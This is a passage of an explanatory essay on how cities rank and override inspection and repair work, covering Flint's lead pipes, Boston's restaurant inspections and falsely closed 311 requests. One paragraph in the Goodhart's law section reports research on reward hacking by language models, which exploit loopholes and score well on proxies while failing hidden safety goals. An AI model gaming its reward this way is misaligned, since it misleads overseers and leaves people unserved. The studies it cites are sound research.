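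## What happens when people overrule the ranking?

An inspector, a manager or a mayor can decide not to follow the system's ranking, which is called an *override*. Simulations like Liu and Garg's don't include overrides, because crews in them go wherever the policy sends them. An override can correct a system that has the wrong objective, but it can also discard a good prediction. In Flint, Michigan, the mayor overruled a model for finding lead pipes, and that decision arguably did some of both.

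### Finding lead pipes in Flint

In April 2014 a state-appointed emergency manager switched Flint's water supply to the Flint River to save money. Officials didn't treat the river water to prevent corrosion, so lead leached into the tap water, largely from the service lines that connect each home to the main in the street. Flint went back to its old supply after 18 months, but the lead lines were still in the ground and nobody knew which homes had them.

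The city's records consisted of over 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of annotated maps. In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) compared these records with what crews saw underground. Of 1,489 lines recorded as copper, about a quarter had at least one section of lead or galvanized steel, which the city also treated as hazardous.

Abernethy and other university researchers built a model that estimates the chance that each home has a hazardous line. A machine-learning program makes a first estimate from the home's age, value and location, the old records, and water tests. A statistical step then adjusts that estimate for the neighborhood. Where crews have dug up few lines, this step moves the estimate toward the citywide average, so that two or three unusual homes don't determine the prediction for a whole precinct.

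The early data were skewed because the first crews had gone to homes that seemed likely to have lead. They found it in the city's section of the line in 165 of 171 digs. A model trained only on homes like these would predict lead almost everywhere. In late 2016 the researchers estimated that Flint needed between 20,600 and 37,100 replacements. The final count was about 13,000, according to Michigan Public's *End of the Line*.

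To get better data, the researchers pushed the city to use hydrovac trucks, which dig a small hole with a jet of water and a vacuum hose. A hydrovac dig cost as little as $250, while an ordinary dig that found only copper cost about $2,500. The researchers chose many of the hydrovac sites themselves, including a representative sample of homes. The proposed rule for gathering data favored homes the model was unsure about, since digging at a home with a 99% score reveals little new. Crews removing lead would start with the homes that had the highest scores.

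The model was correct for about 92% of 1,606 homes held back from training, but Flint never followed it strictly. Abernethy and colleagues write that it had less influence on which homes got new pipes, because those choices were more political. Up to September 2017, about 81% of replacement visits found a hazardous line, compared with 98% in a simulation that followed the model's advice throughout. Staff were already choosing homes by age and water quality, so they deserve some of the credit for the program's early success.

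### From 70% to 15%

Through 2017, crews in Flint checked 8,833 homes and replaced lines at 6,228 of them, or about 70%. AECOM, a national engineering firm, then took over under a $5 million contract. By mid-December 2018 it had explored 10,531 properties and found 1,567 lines to replace, or about 15%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint*.

Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, work out what this does to costs. Flint paid contractors $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace. With a hit rate of r, the cost in dollars of each replaced line is therefore

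5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1)

That comes to about $6,300 at 70% and $22,000 at 15%. The second figure is probably too high for 2018, because AECOM did some of its exploring with cheaper hydrovac trucks.

The hit rate fell much further than would be expected from crews having already dug at the likeliest homes. Subtracting the work done through 2017 from the program's final totals shows that between 25% and 30% of the remaining lines were hazardous, depending on whether vacant homes count. Crews choosing addresses at random in 2018 would have found far more lead than AECOM did.

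The reason is where they dug. Webb and colleagues list the precincts with the most digs in 2018 and those where the model expected the most lead. Here are some of each:

| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Hit rate the model expected | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 28 | 58 | 84% | 100% |
| 39 | 10 | 85% | 87% |
| 31 | 0 | 93% | no digs |

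The model overestimated the lead in precincts 8 and 10 but correctly predicted that they had less than the others. A crew deciding where to go next mainly needs to know how the precincts rank.

### Why the city stopped following the model

A failed handover was part of the change. AECOM signed its contract on December 28, 2017, almost three months after the previous manager's ended. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's builders, told a court that AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, hadn't answered five emails. Wong said the firm had only a "heat map" of the city, while Schwartz said the researchers had offered a score for every address.

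The rest was deliberate. Mayor Karen Weaver asked AECOM to work in every city council ward and to dig up every house on the blocks it selected. Wong said the administration "did not want to have to explain to a councilperson" why a district had no work. Weaver said residents had complained that crews did a neighbor's house and not theirs. In mid-2018, some lines that had looked like copper through the small hydrovac hole also turned out to contain lead. Weaver then ordered full excavations, which cost several times as much but gave what she called "a 100 percent guarantee".

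Wong's strongest reason was that, without a dig, the city would have to ask people to trust a computer model, and residents were "just not going to trust that". Officials had already told them that the water was fine when it wasn't. Someone with a 5% chance of having a lead pipe might reasonably keep buying bottled water.

### Was a dig that found copper a waste?

The model's supporters counted those digs as a waste, and they were if the aim was to remove as much lead as possible on a fixed budget. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that had sued the city, took this view, as did a pastor on its side of the case, who said the number of lead pipes removed was what mattered. But if the city owed every household a definite answer, it would eventually have to pay to dig up the copper lines, whatever the order. In that case the hit rate was the wrong objective,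 and a low one in 2018 would mean a higher one later.

The order still mattered because, as in Kleinrock's queues, it changes who waits, though not the amount of work. Suppose a city has two neighborhoods of 100 homes each, an old one where 90 homes have lead lines and a newer one where 5 do. Crews need a year for each neighborhood. Whichever they do first, they dig 200 holes and every household has its answer within two years. If they start with the old neighborhood, households spend about 53 years in total living with a lead line. If they start with the newer one, the total is about 138 years.

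The goal of giving households certainty can't justify the order Flint used, because checking 10,531 homes where lead was common would have given just as many households an answer. Only the wish to have crews visibly at work in every ward explains that order, and digging the same number of holes in each ward is a poor kind of fairness when the danger is so unequal. From January to August 2018, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46. In the Fifth Ward, they dug at 163 and found it at 156.

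The Fifth Ward figures also suggest that Weaver could have achieved most of what the mayor's office wanted with little delay in removing lead. Crews could have dug at every house there, leaving no neighbor out, and still found lead most of the time. The city could have ranked blocks by predicted lead and still done whole blocks, because the delay came from starting with the wrong ones.

Schwartz estimated that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines at the end of 2018. Route Fifty concluded that the city might have removed nearly all of the remaining lead in 2018 by using the 2017 method. If so, around 5,000 households kept a dangerous pipe for at least a year longer because of the order in which the city dug.

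It is hard to say how much harm that did. The 2017 legal settlement provided for faucet filters and home visits through 2018, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*, and Flint had long since stopped using river water. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) gives lead levels from the first half of 2019. The 90th percentile was 3 parts per billion at first and 6 after the state added more verified high-risk homes, against a federal action level of 15 at the time. These numbers may be somewhat low because Flint was breaking the sampling rules by testing too few high-risk homes. People who waited probably drank much less lead than in 2015, but they carried nearly all of the remaining risk.

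There is also a practical argument against targeting. CBS News reports that the settlement sent money first to homes with known lead lines, at NRDC's insistence. That kept crews from working through neighborhoods systematically, and the city had to check every pipe anyway. Newark, New Jersey, learned from this and had its contractors go block by block. The simulations by Abernethy and colleagues leave out the time crews spend moving between scattered homes, so they can't settle the question. But Newark also made replacement mandatory and let renters approve the work, so going block by block may not explain its success.

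Digging alone didn't make people certain about their pipes either. Betty Bell, a Flint resident, kept buying bottled water for years and repeatedly called the city about her pipes. When someone finally called back, they told her that records showed a check in 2017. In 2019, according to NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*, the plaintiffs and the model's builders began planning a public map of the known or likely pipe material at each home. Such a map gives people who are still waiting a rough answer at almost no cost.

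### Back to the model, and then every house

Michigan, which was reimbursing the contractors, said it would suspend payments because Flint had stopped putting likely lead lines first. In February 2019 the city agreed to go back to the model and dig first at the addresses with the highest predicted risk. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* puts that list at up to 5,200 addresses, and the court later put it at about 4,000. With few exceptions, crews couldn't dig anywhere else until they had finished the list. Webb and colleagues report that hit rates returned almost to their earlier level.

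The next year the city tried to use predictions in the opposite way, asking to skip about 180 homes in two neighborhoods because it believed they were too new to have lead lines. The judge refused. The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the homes, and crews had already dug up eight lines there, three of which had needed replacement. More fundamentally, the judge held that the likelihood of finding lead "addresses only the question of priority" and doesn't excuse the city from doing the work.

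Under that ruling, every eligible home got a dig, as Weaver wanted, and the prediction decided only how soon, as NRDC wanted. A home that the model wrongly scored low would wait longer but still get checked.

The program was due to finish in January 2020 but ended in summer 2026, when crews inspected the last line. They had excavated about 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lines, cut and capped 1,380 more, and found copper at 18,950. The city disconnected the water where owners refused an inspection, and Michigan Public reports that it isn't clear how many properties lost service this way. NBC Palm Springs' *Flint Replaces All Active Lead Water Lines After Decade-Long Effort* (2026) quotes a plaintiff, Melissa Mays, who blames the delay on a change of engineering firms in 2020 and trouble getting onto private property. The pandemic also stopped work for a time. The 2018 override was one of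 several causes of delay, and probably not the largest.

### Boston's inspectors get a mixed list

In Flint, top officials ordered the departure from the model. In Boston, the inspectors themselves departed from the ranking, and because the city ran a trial, researchers could see what each inspector would have done without the computer.

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results without naming the city, but an earlier version, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), identifies it. Unless otherwise noted, the figures in the next few paragraphs come from a later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues), which gives the most detail.

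Boston wanted to inspect every restaurant at least twice a year, but inspectors were reaching only 40% of them. In February and March 2016, the head inspector asked each inspector to rank the restaurants in their area in the order they planned to visit them. The city's data team added the top picks from two other methods. One ranked restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections. The other was a machine-learning model from a public contest with more than 700 entrants, trained on past inspections and Yelp data. The team shuffled all the picks into one list and asked inspectors to work down it. The team told inspectors that some restaurants came from city data, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

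Violations count for one, two or five points depending on how serious they are. The table covers restaurants that only one of the three methods ranked in its top 20:

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share that inspectors visited | Average points at those visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Past average only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Machine-learning model only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

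Picks from the simple average and the machine-learning model both turned up over 50% more violations than the inspectors' own picks. Each inspector had picks from all three sources, so differences in inspectors' strictness, which distorted Chicago's model, should largely cancel out. The average did about as well as the machine-learning model, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizable difference. That is encouraging for small cities, which can compute an average from a spreadsheet of old inspections.

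Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit the computer's picks as their own, and nearly all of them favored their own. The city kept experimenting with targeting for a few years and then dropped it.

### Did the inspectors know better?

The inspectors might have been serving goals that the algorithms ignored, so Glaeser and colleagues tested several. When asked, inspectors most often mentioned distance, but they had often passed over a computer-picked restaurant that was closer than the one they drove to next. The restaurants they chose had gone an average of 181 days since the last inspection, compared with 165 for those picked by the simple average and 153 for those picked by the model, though these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The inspectors didn't find more of the serious violations, and they didn't favor popular restaurants, where a problem would affect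 more customers.

The inspectors favored older businesses. The restaurants that only they picked had a mean age of 7.3 years, compared with 3.2 years for the simple average's picks and 1.7 for the model's. The inspectors also picked somewhat more chains and seafood restaurants. People involved in the trial said that inspectors associated features like these with violations. The most likely explanation is that inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb more than the records, although the records were the better guide.

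The published article is slightly more favorable to the inspectors than the draft. Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve the department's other objectives, but that the overrides didn't improve outcomes overall.

It is risky for other cities to assume they would get the same result, partly because nobody knows what inspectors would have found at the restaurants they skipped. If inspectors passed over the computer's picks that they knew to be clean, the 11.8 points in the table reflect their knowledge as well as the model's rankings, and following the whole list would have produced a smaller figure. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors had not limited their visits to the computer's highest-ranked picks. That is reassuring, but the check can't detect knowledge that never entered the rankings.

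The later draft also doesn't test whether inspectors were pursuing fairness, though the 2019 version acknowledged that they might care about it as well as the number of violations. The 2019 version found that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine and less likely to pick chains, and that some inspection departments are sensitive about such targeting. An inspector who avoided visiting a fourth immigrant-owned restaurant in a row would look the same in these data as one who was being stubborn.

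Boston was typical in leaving the choice to inspectors. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 departments, and all of them gave inspectors considerable authority, including those that had tried using data to set priorities. The draft, based on interviews with 29 departments, gives some of the reasons. One manager pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season starts, which software might miss. Two departments said that letting inspectors choose their own routes protects them from burnout. In one department with algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used them.

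### What an override can tell a city

An inspector who skips the top name on a list may know something about that restaurant, may be pursuing a goal that the list leaves out, or may be wrong. The city's records look the same in all three cases. Boston could narrow down the reason only because the trial had recorded the inspectors' own choices beforehand and researchers had measured the goals inspectors said they had.

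A city can do something similar without a trial. If the person overruling the ranking has better information, the cases they choose should turn out worse on the measure the ranking already uses. The cases chosen in Boston didn't. If the person has another goal, they should be able to name it, and their choices should do better on it. Flint's mayor, Weaver, wanted to give households an answer and to work in every ward. The 2018 digs did as well as any others would have on the first goal and better on the second. This is evidence that Flint's objective had been too narrow, but it also shows that covering every ward left other people exposed to lead.

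The reasons inspectors give for overriding a ranking need checking, because people don't always know why they choose as they do. If a city added distance to its ranking because inspectors mentioned it, they would probably still skip the computer's picks. Adding distance is still reasonable, since a shuffled list would have sent inspectors back and forth across their areas if they had followed it strictly. Recording each override and the reason given for it makes these checks possible.

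Averages can also hide individuals whose judgment is better than the algorithm's. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive risk scores for defendants, cites a finding that a subset of judges do better than the algorithm. It also cites a study of sentencing in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when judges would depart from the score. Courtrooms differ from inspection departments, but both findings are reasons not to treat inspectors as a uniform group. Some overrides may be worth building into the model, while others may bring in the favoritism that a city bought the software to avoid.

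A lack of overrides doesn't show that the objective is right, either. In an experiment in Hangzhou, China, officials received AI risk scores to help them divide up food safety inspections. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (2026) reports that the AI-guided plan sent no inspectors to fresh food stores because their predicted risk was very low. Nobody would learn whether the score was wrong unless an official overrode the plan and sent a few inspectors there.

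## How can a city tell that the objective is wrong?

Suppose an official in Hangzhou overrides the plan and sends a few inspectors to fresh food stores, where they find spoiled meat. The city now knows its plan missed something, but not why. The score may predict the wrong thing, or predict the right thing badly. The city may also have too few inspectors to reach those stores under any plan. The cause matters because a more accurate model won't fix a wrong objective, and extra inspectors working from a bad list will mostly make more visits to the wrong places.

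### Telling the faults apart

A city can tell these faults apart if it can name the harm it wants to prevent. It first asks whether a different list, with the same number of visits, would have prevented much more of that harm. If not, the city is short of capacity. If so, the city checks whether the score accurately predicted its target, such as citations. If it didn't, the city needs a better model. If it did, but ranked dangerous buildings too low for inspectors to visit, the target is wrong.

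*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes how Garg and two colleagues study whether New York's parks department could make a better list of tree reports to inspect. They estimate how risky each report is, then compare the best set the department could have inspected with the set it did inspect.

An auditor can fail because it reviews too few cases or because it judges them badly. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated AI programs allocating scarce resources while another program audited their decisions for bias. Limited to one review per turn, the auditor covered 65.6% of the cases instead of all of them. It still caught about as much of the bias in the cases it did review, so an auditor with better judgment would have helped little. Having it review the riskiest decisions first recovered most of the lost coverage.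 A staff shortage can therefore be partly a problem of order, so it makes sense for a city to check how its list is ordered before asking for more people.

### Targets met on paper

The easiest sign to spot is that departments meet their deadlines while residents keep waiting. In Dallas, one request about parking space markings went back and forth between two departments four times. At each transfer, staff closed the request as complete and opened a new one, due in 10 business days. After 25 business days, the city concluded that the markings were the property owner's responsibility. Another resident waited 20 days for a trash cart. Across both cases, the departments met nine of their ten deadlines, according to the Dallas City Auditor's *Audit of Communications & Customer Experience/311 Service Level Agreements* (2026).

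Only about 5% of requests were transferred in the 18 months the auditor reviewed. The sanitation department said that nearly all of its transfers came from eight types of request that need several steps by design. That is a good reason to have transfers, but it doesn't explain why the clock should restart at each one.

The same audit describes what looks like a shortage of capacity. Dallas aimed to fix 98% of routine potholes within three business days and managed 87%. For routine street repairs, it managed 79% against a target of 92%. Managers blamed the number of requests, the weather, broken equipment and unfilled jobs. They may be right, but the city also handled 95% of flashing traffic signals on time against a target of 80%. Signal technicians probably can't fill potholes, but part of their budget could pay for people who can. The auditor recommended meeting the targets or, if necessary,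 comparing them with past performance. Lowering the targets would remove the shortfall from the reports without increasing the number of repairs.

In other cases, a city closes a request without fixing the problem. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) describes a pothole request that the city marked "completed" although nobody had filled the hole. Road construction had prevented the work, but only staff could see the note explaining this. Building inspectors close duplicate complaints as "no cause", telling callers that the problem doesn't exist. Someone who reports a sewer cave-in sees a 20-day estimate that covers only the first step, while all the steps add up to 110 days.

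The inspector general's staff gathered complaints about false closures from ward offices and a survey but didn't estimate how common such closures are. In *Get It Done Application and Service Requests Management*, San Diego's city auditors reported inaccurate or misleading closing details in 19% of the cases they reviewed. The share of unfinished work could be lower, because a city can complete a repair and still send a misleading message.

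A similar problem appeared in Edmonton, Canada, where auditors found that some departments closed requests before finishing the work, possibly to improve the percentage closed on time. Those departments hadn't documented any such measure or set a target for it, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Audit raises questions about handling of 311 calls* (2023).

### Checking the street instead of the record

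The best evidence on false closures comes from people who checked the records against conditions on the street. In New York, police handle 311 complaints about illegal parking, including misuse of city employees' parking permits. As a test, investigators reported several cases of permit misuse themselves. The police took no enforcement action in any of them and didn't respond to half, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Finds Flaws and Makes Recommendations for Improvement* (2024). Police closed nearly a quarter of all complaints about illegal parking and permit misuse within 20 minutes.

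*Why Does the NYPD Ignore So Many Parking Complaints?*, published in Vital City, describes a later, larger test. For a week, the researchers' software watched 21 city traffic cameras pointed at places where parking is plainly illegal, such as bike lanes and fire hydrants, and filed 588 complaints. In more than 52% of the cases, vehicles were parked illegally when the police closed the complaint. The police closed about 9% of the complaints in less than a minute, the fastest in 14 seconds.

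Some of those vehicles may have arrived after an officer moved the first one along, and the 52% isn't a citywide rate because the researchers picked locations with a clear view. The 14 seconds are harder to explain, unless an officer happened to be standing there. They also suggest that the problem wasn't simply a lack of staff. A department that was only short of staff would have a long list of open complaints, but this one had a short list and blocked bike lanes. A department judged by time to closure scores best when it closes complaints without acting on them.

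### One call for a whole building

New York's heat complaints are a harder case because they involve more than one fault. During nine freezing days in early 2026, tenants filed over 30,000 complaints about heat and hot water, the most on record. The housing agency flagged 58% of them as duplicates of an earlier complaint from the same building. When staff close the first complaint in a group, the rest close with it. Staff closed nearly 10,000 duplicates after phoning someone in the building, according to City Limits' *How NYC Closed Tens of Thousands of ‘No Heat’ Complaints* (2026).

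In one Brooklyn building, the agency closed the complaints for Nicole Gallan's apartment because another tenant had said the heat was back. After City Limits wrote about it, inspectors returned and found a broken radiator in Gallan's apartment and a bedroom below the legal temperature.

The agency is short of capacity, and grouping a building's complaints makes sense where one boiler heats every apartment. But it is a mistake to treat the building as one case when each apartment has its own heater or a radiator has failed. The algorithm that picks inspectors' next stop can't correct this, because it uses only open complaints. Hiring more inspectors wouldn't correct it either if the city never sends them to those apartments. A cheap remedy would be to automatically text each person who complained and ask whether the heat is back before closing that person's case.

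### Goodhart's law

These cases are examples of Goodhart's law, under which a measure gets worse once it becomes a target. As long as nobody cares about the closing date, crews close a request when they finish the job, so the share closed on time is a fair guide to how much work gets done. Once managers press for a higher share, staff can raise it by working faster or by closing more records, which takes a few clicks rather than a crew and a truck. This can happen without dishonesty, as in Dallas, where the departments were following the normal procedure. One warning sign is a rise in both on-time closures and repeat calls about the same addresses.

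AI researchers call the equivalent behavior *reward hacking*. Developers can't score a model in training on what people truly want, so they use a proxy, such as a rating or an automatic test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says reward hacking occurs when training pushes a model toward outputs that score higher on the proxy but are worse by the true standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews one comparison in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, and a version with further trial-and-error training did so at 13.9%. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on hidden safety goals, even without training on the task. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extends the idea to laws, where a model can learn to exploit gaps in regulations because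 doing so raises its reward. City departments have a similar problem, but a clerk who closes a complaint too early knows what the caller wanted, and a manager can ask the clerk about it. Software that a city rewards for closing complaints may find the same shortcut and apply it to every request at once.

### Inspecting at random

Like Chicago with its restaurants, any city has inspection results only for the places it visited, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Those places are a poor guide to the others because the city chose them for a high score, a complaint or an inspector's hunch. If the city instead picks addresses at random from the places its ranking passed over, the sample differs from the rest only by luck. The city can give some places a higher chance of selection than others, as long as it knows those chances and corrects for them. Only random selection gives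 an unbiased view of what the ranking misses.

Suppose a city has 5,400 apartment buildings and can make 500 visits a year. A model predicts which buildings will get a citation, but the city wants to prevent dangers such as a blocked exit or no heat. Inspectors visit the 400 buildings with the highest scores and 100 drawn at random from the other 5,000. The model predicts citations at 95% of the top group and 20% of the rest.

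In the random sample, inspectors find eight dangerous buildings. Each sampled building stands for 50, so the ranking has passed over about 400 dangerous ones. Three quite different cities could get that result:

| City | Cited, top 400 | Cited, sample | Dangerous, top 400 | Dangerous, sample | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 21% | 5% | 8% | Objective |
| B | 41% | 40% | 8% | 8% | Prediction |
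| C | 96% | 20% | 90% | 8% | Capacity |

City A's model predicted citations almost perfectly, but dangerous buildings are no more common at the top of its list than elsewhere. The city has about 420 of them, so 500 visits could have reached every one. City B's model can't even predict citations. City C's list works well, but the city has about 760 dangerous buildings, and a perfect list of 500 would still leave about 260 unvisited. A better model would help City C a little, but the city mostly needs more inspectors.

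A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If eight buildings in it are dangerous, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%, or 200 to 750 buildings. At the high end, cities A and B would need more inspectors too. The sample can also miss rare dangers entirely. If one building in 500 has a serious gas leak, a sample of 100 has about an 82% chance of including none.

The better its ranking works, the more discoveries a city gives up by inspecting a random sample instead. If 60 of the next 100 buildings on City C's list are dangerous, City C gives up 52 discoveries, while City A gives up almost none. A city doesn't know in advance which of these it resembles, so it could start with a few dozen random visits a year and add up the results. Some owners who have done nothing wrong will also have to let an inspector in.

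The sample also misses anything that inspectors don't record. In Chicago, citation rates differed mainly because some inspectors were stricter, so a city should also choose at random which inspector visits each sampled address. The sample also leaves out places missing from the list it is drawn from, such as an illegal basement apartment or a damaged tree that nobody has reported.

### Comparing places at every stage

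A ranking can treat neighborhoods fairly at one stage while later decisions undo the effect. Laufer, Pierson and Garg, in *End-to-end Auditing of Decision Pipelines*, looked for this in New York's tree requests. At each stage they compared reports from richer and poorer census tracts with the same level of risk:

| Decision | Which tracts do better |
|---|---|
| Whether to inspect a report | Lower-income |
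| How soon to inspect it | Higher-income |
| Whether to order work after an inspection | Higher-income |
| Whether to complete the work ordered | Higher-income |
| How soon to do the work | Higher-income |

At the same level of risk, a neighborhood with 10% higher income got its inspection about one day sooner and its repair about two days sooner. These results are preliminary and use only part of the data. Still, someone who checked only which reports got an inspection would have concluded that the department favored poorer areas. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the department did better at that stage because earlier audits had focused on it. If so, that stage had become a poor measure of the department's overall fairness, as Goodhart's law would predict.

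A similar problem appeared in a hiring program. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined the system that Barcelona's employment agency uses to match people with jobs. Women were 51.5% of those who registered and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference, but a check of each stage found five disparities, including one in who made the shortlist for full-time jobs.

Comparing reports of equal risk, as Laufer and colleagues did, avoids a problem called *inframarginality*. Suppose a city inspects every tree that scores 7 or more for danger. In one neighborhood most of those trees score 7, and in another most score 10. The second neighborhood looks neglected because its average inspected tree is much more dangerous, even though the city applied the same rule in both.

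Equal risk is hard to establish for reports that nobody inspected. Laufer and colleagues estimated risk with a model trained on inspected reports, so the estimates could be wrong in the places inspectors avoid. Inspecting a random sample of reports would supply the missing ratings.

Comparing stages requires no extra inspections, but someone has to link records from several departments. Chicago's inspector general tried in 2023 to calculate how long the city took to fix sewer cave-ins but couldn't because the data were too inconsistent. The comparison also can't detect service that is equally bad everywhere, and it shows where a gap arises but not why. The NYC Comptroller (2025) found high fines for building violations among homeowners in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods, and traced them partly to the Department of Buildings' reliance on anonymous 311 complaints. Changing how inspectors rank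 complaints would not remove that source of the gap.

### Working out the weights a city already uses

A city that has never written down its weights can estimate them from its past decisions. Suppose ten more visits to Westside would find one dangerous tree, and ten more to Eastside would find four. If the city leaves its inspectors where they are, it is acting as if one dangerous tree in Westside mattered as much as four in Eastside. By a rough version of this calculation, using average hit rates, Flint chose its 2018 digs as if one lead line in the Second Ward mattered as much as about 25 in the Fifth.

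The same reasoning works for deadlines. Under Liu and Garg's square-root rule, if two kinds of request arrive in equal numbers, their weights are inversely proportional to the squares of their promised times. New York's published targets of 14 days for tree hazards and 8 for illegal damage would then imply that damage is about three times as important as hazards, because (14 ÷ 8)² is roughly 3.

The city can show such a figure to the officials responsible and ask whether they meant it. They may defend it as a choice, which others can then dispute, or they may be appalled and recognize a fault. The calculation needs only old records and some analyst time, but it doesn't show whether the figure reflects a preference or a mistake. Officials who wrongly believed that Westside's trees were in worse condition would produce the same figure as officials who cared more about Westside.

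### Rerunning the list

Trying other weights takes even less work, since the city only has to run its ranking again. In the four-job list from the section on queues, the cracked balcony came first by danger, and the broken sidewalk came first by the neighborhood's usual wait. If the city mixes the two weights, the sidewalk overtakes the balcony once the usual wait makes up more than 25% of the mix. The deck permit stays third and the apartment plans stay last whatever the mix, so people who disagree about these two goals disagree only about whether the balcony or the sidewalk should come first.

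If the top of the list barely changes under any weights that someone would defend, the exact weights matter little. Otherwise, whoever sets the weights is deciding who gets served. But rerunning the list with different weights can't reveal a goal that has no column in the data, such as housing the apartment building's future tenants.

### Overrides, appeals and second calls

Logging each override and the reason for it takes staff a minute or two per case. The log's main weakness is that people may write down whatever reason is quickest. Cities don't always keep even the records their own rules call for. Dallas requires its 311 office to review, every quarter, the urgent requests that staff escalated because nobody had resolved them in time. The city auditor found that the office wasn't doing this, partly because its software doesn't keep a request's interim progress after somebody closes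 it.

Appeals show where residents think the ranking or the inspection went wrong. A second call about a closed request is an informal appeal, and counting such calls by category and neighborhood is easy. But the count also reflects who has the time and confidence to keep calling. Tenants at one New York address called more than 150 times during the nine-day cold spell, and a tenant organizer told City Limits that it takes repeated calls to get an inspector to come. In Chicago, residents told the inspector general that unexplained closures had discouraged them from using 311 at all. Many of the New York homeowners with high fines had received default judgments, usually issued when someone doesn't respond, so a log of appeals would leave them out.

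To hear from people who don't appeal, a city can text a random sample of people whose requests it closed last month and ask whether the problem is gone. A few hundred texts would cost much less than a few hundred inspections, but some people won't answer, and the sample won't include people who never contacted the city.

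## Who should set the objective?

When a city finds that its ranking favors the wrong cases, it is often unclear who should choose a better objective. Oakland's council voted on its paving formula in public. More often, the objective is set by people who don't think of themselves as making policy, like the analysts in Chicago who chose to predict critical citations.

### Who sets it now

A data scientist often makes this choice early in a project, when turning a vague aim into something a program can predict. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from outside city queues. ImpactPro, a program from the health company Optum, was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but its developers had it predict costs. People with poor access to care cost less, so cost is a poor guide to how sick they are. In Allegheny County, a tool for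 deciding which families to investigate for child maltreatment predicts whether a child will enter foster care or be referred repeatedly within two years. Officials make the foster care decisions, so the tool partly predicts what officials will do, much as Chicago's model partly predicted what inspectors would write.

When a city buys software, the vendor may already have chosen its objective. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that governments often make policy this way without noticing. In one of their examples, summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, a state used software in criminal sentencing. It wasn't evident that the state had ever discussed how the software should use a defendant's gender, and the vendor seems to have decided. US administrative law expects agencies to give reasons for policy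 decisions, but agencies tend to treat such purchases as ordinary contracts. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat a purchase as policymaking whenever the system's design settles a policy question.

In Dallas, somebody had to decide that the paint on a chimney deserved a blight score of 2 rather than 1. If council members approve a contract for such software without asking how the scale works, they leave that decision to whoever sets it up. Some purchases may get even less scrutiny. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* warns that AI proposals can bypass a local government's usual bidding process, where a review would normally happen.

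Houston bases its deadlines on past performance. Under the city's *Citywide Service Request Response Standards* (2022), a manager designated by the mayor sets a deadline for each of more than 200 types of request, using past data to choose one that departments can meet 90% of the time. A department that falls below 90% in any month must explain why and estimate when it will recover. It can also ask the manager to change the deadline to better match its response times.

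Suppose a Houston department closes 90% of pothole requests within 10 days, so its deadline is 10 days. It then loses some of its crew, and closing 90% takes 15 days. For a few months the department misses its target and writes explanations. Once the manager resets the deadline to 15 days, the department is back at 90%, and residents wait 50% longer. The new deadline reflects what the department can do, which is useful to someone with a pothole outside their house. But nobody has had to decide whether pothole repair was the right place to lose staff.

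The City of Houston's 2016 *Houston 311 Service Request Index* set deadlines of 4 days for collecting a dead animal, 7 days for a landlord violation in an apartment building, and 365 working days, or nearly a year and a half, for an unsafe boarding house. Boarding house cases may take that long, but a department that took 16 months over one would have met its deadline. Since 2022, any deadline over 30 days has needed a written explanation, which the city emails to the person who makes the request.

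In December 2025 Houston's public dashboard gave the city an A for parking violations, a D for potholes and an F for garbage collection. In *City of Houston dashboard tracks and grades 311 service requests* (Haider, 2025), one resident said the city was interested in "driving revenue" and not delivering services. The grades don't show whether that is true. If they compare departments with deadlines based on past performance, an A for parking means only that enforcement is about as quick as it used to be.

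Elected officials who set deadlines can weigh priorities but may promise more than crews can deliver, as Liu and Garg point out. New York's parks department told the researchers that its published deadlines were too inaccurate to guide its work.

### What a city has to publish

Since 2008, New York has required its agencies to set deadlines for 311 requests. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 27* (2021) requires the 311 center to post those deadlines online and notify an agency when a request passes its deadline. Each agency chooses its own deadlines, and the law doesn't require it to explain them. Residents can look up the parks department's deadlines for tree hazards and illegal damage, but the law doesn't entitle them to know how the department weighs one against the other.

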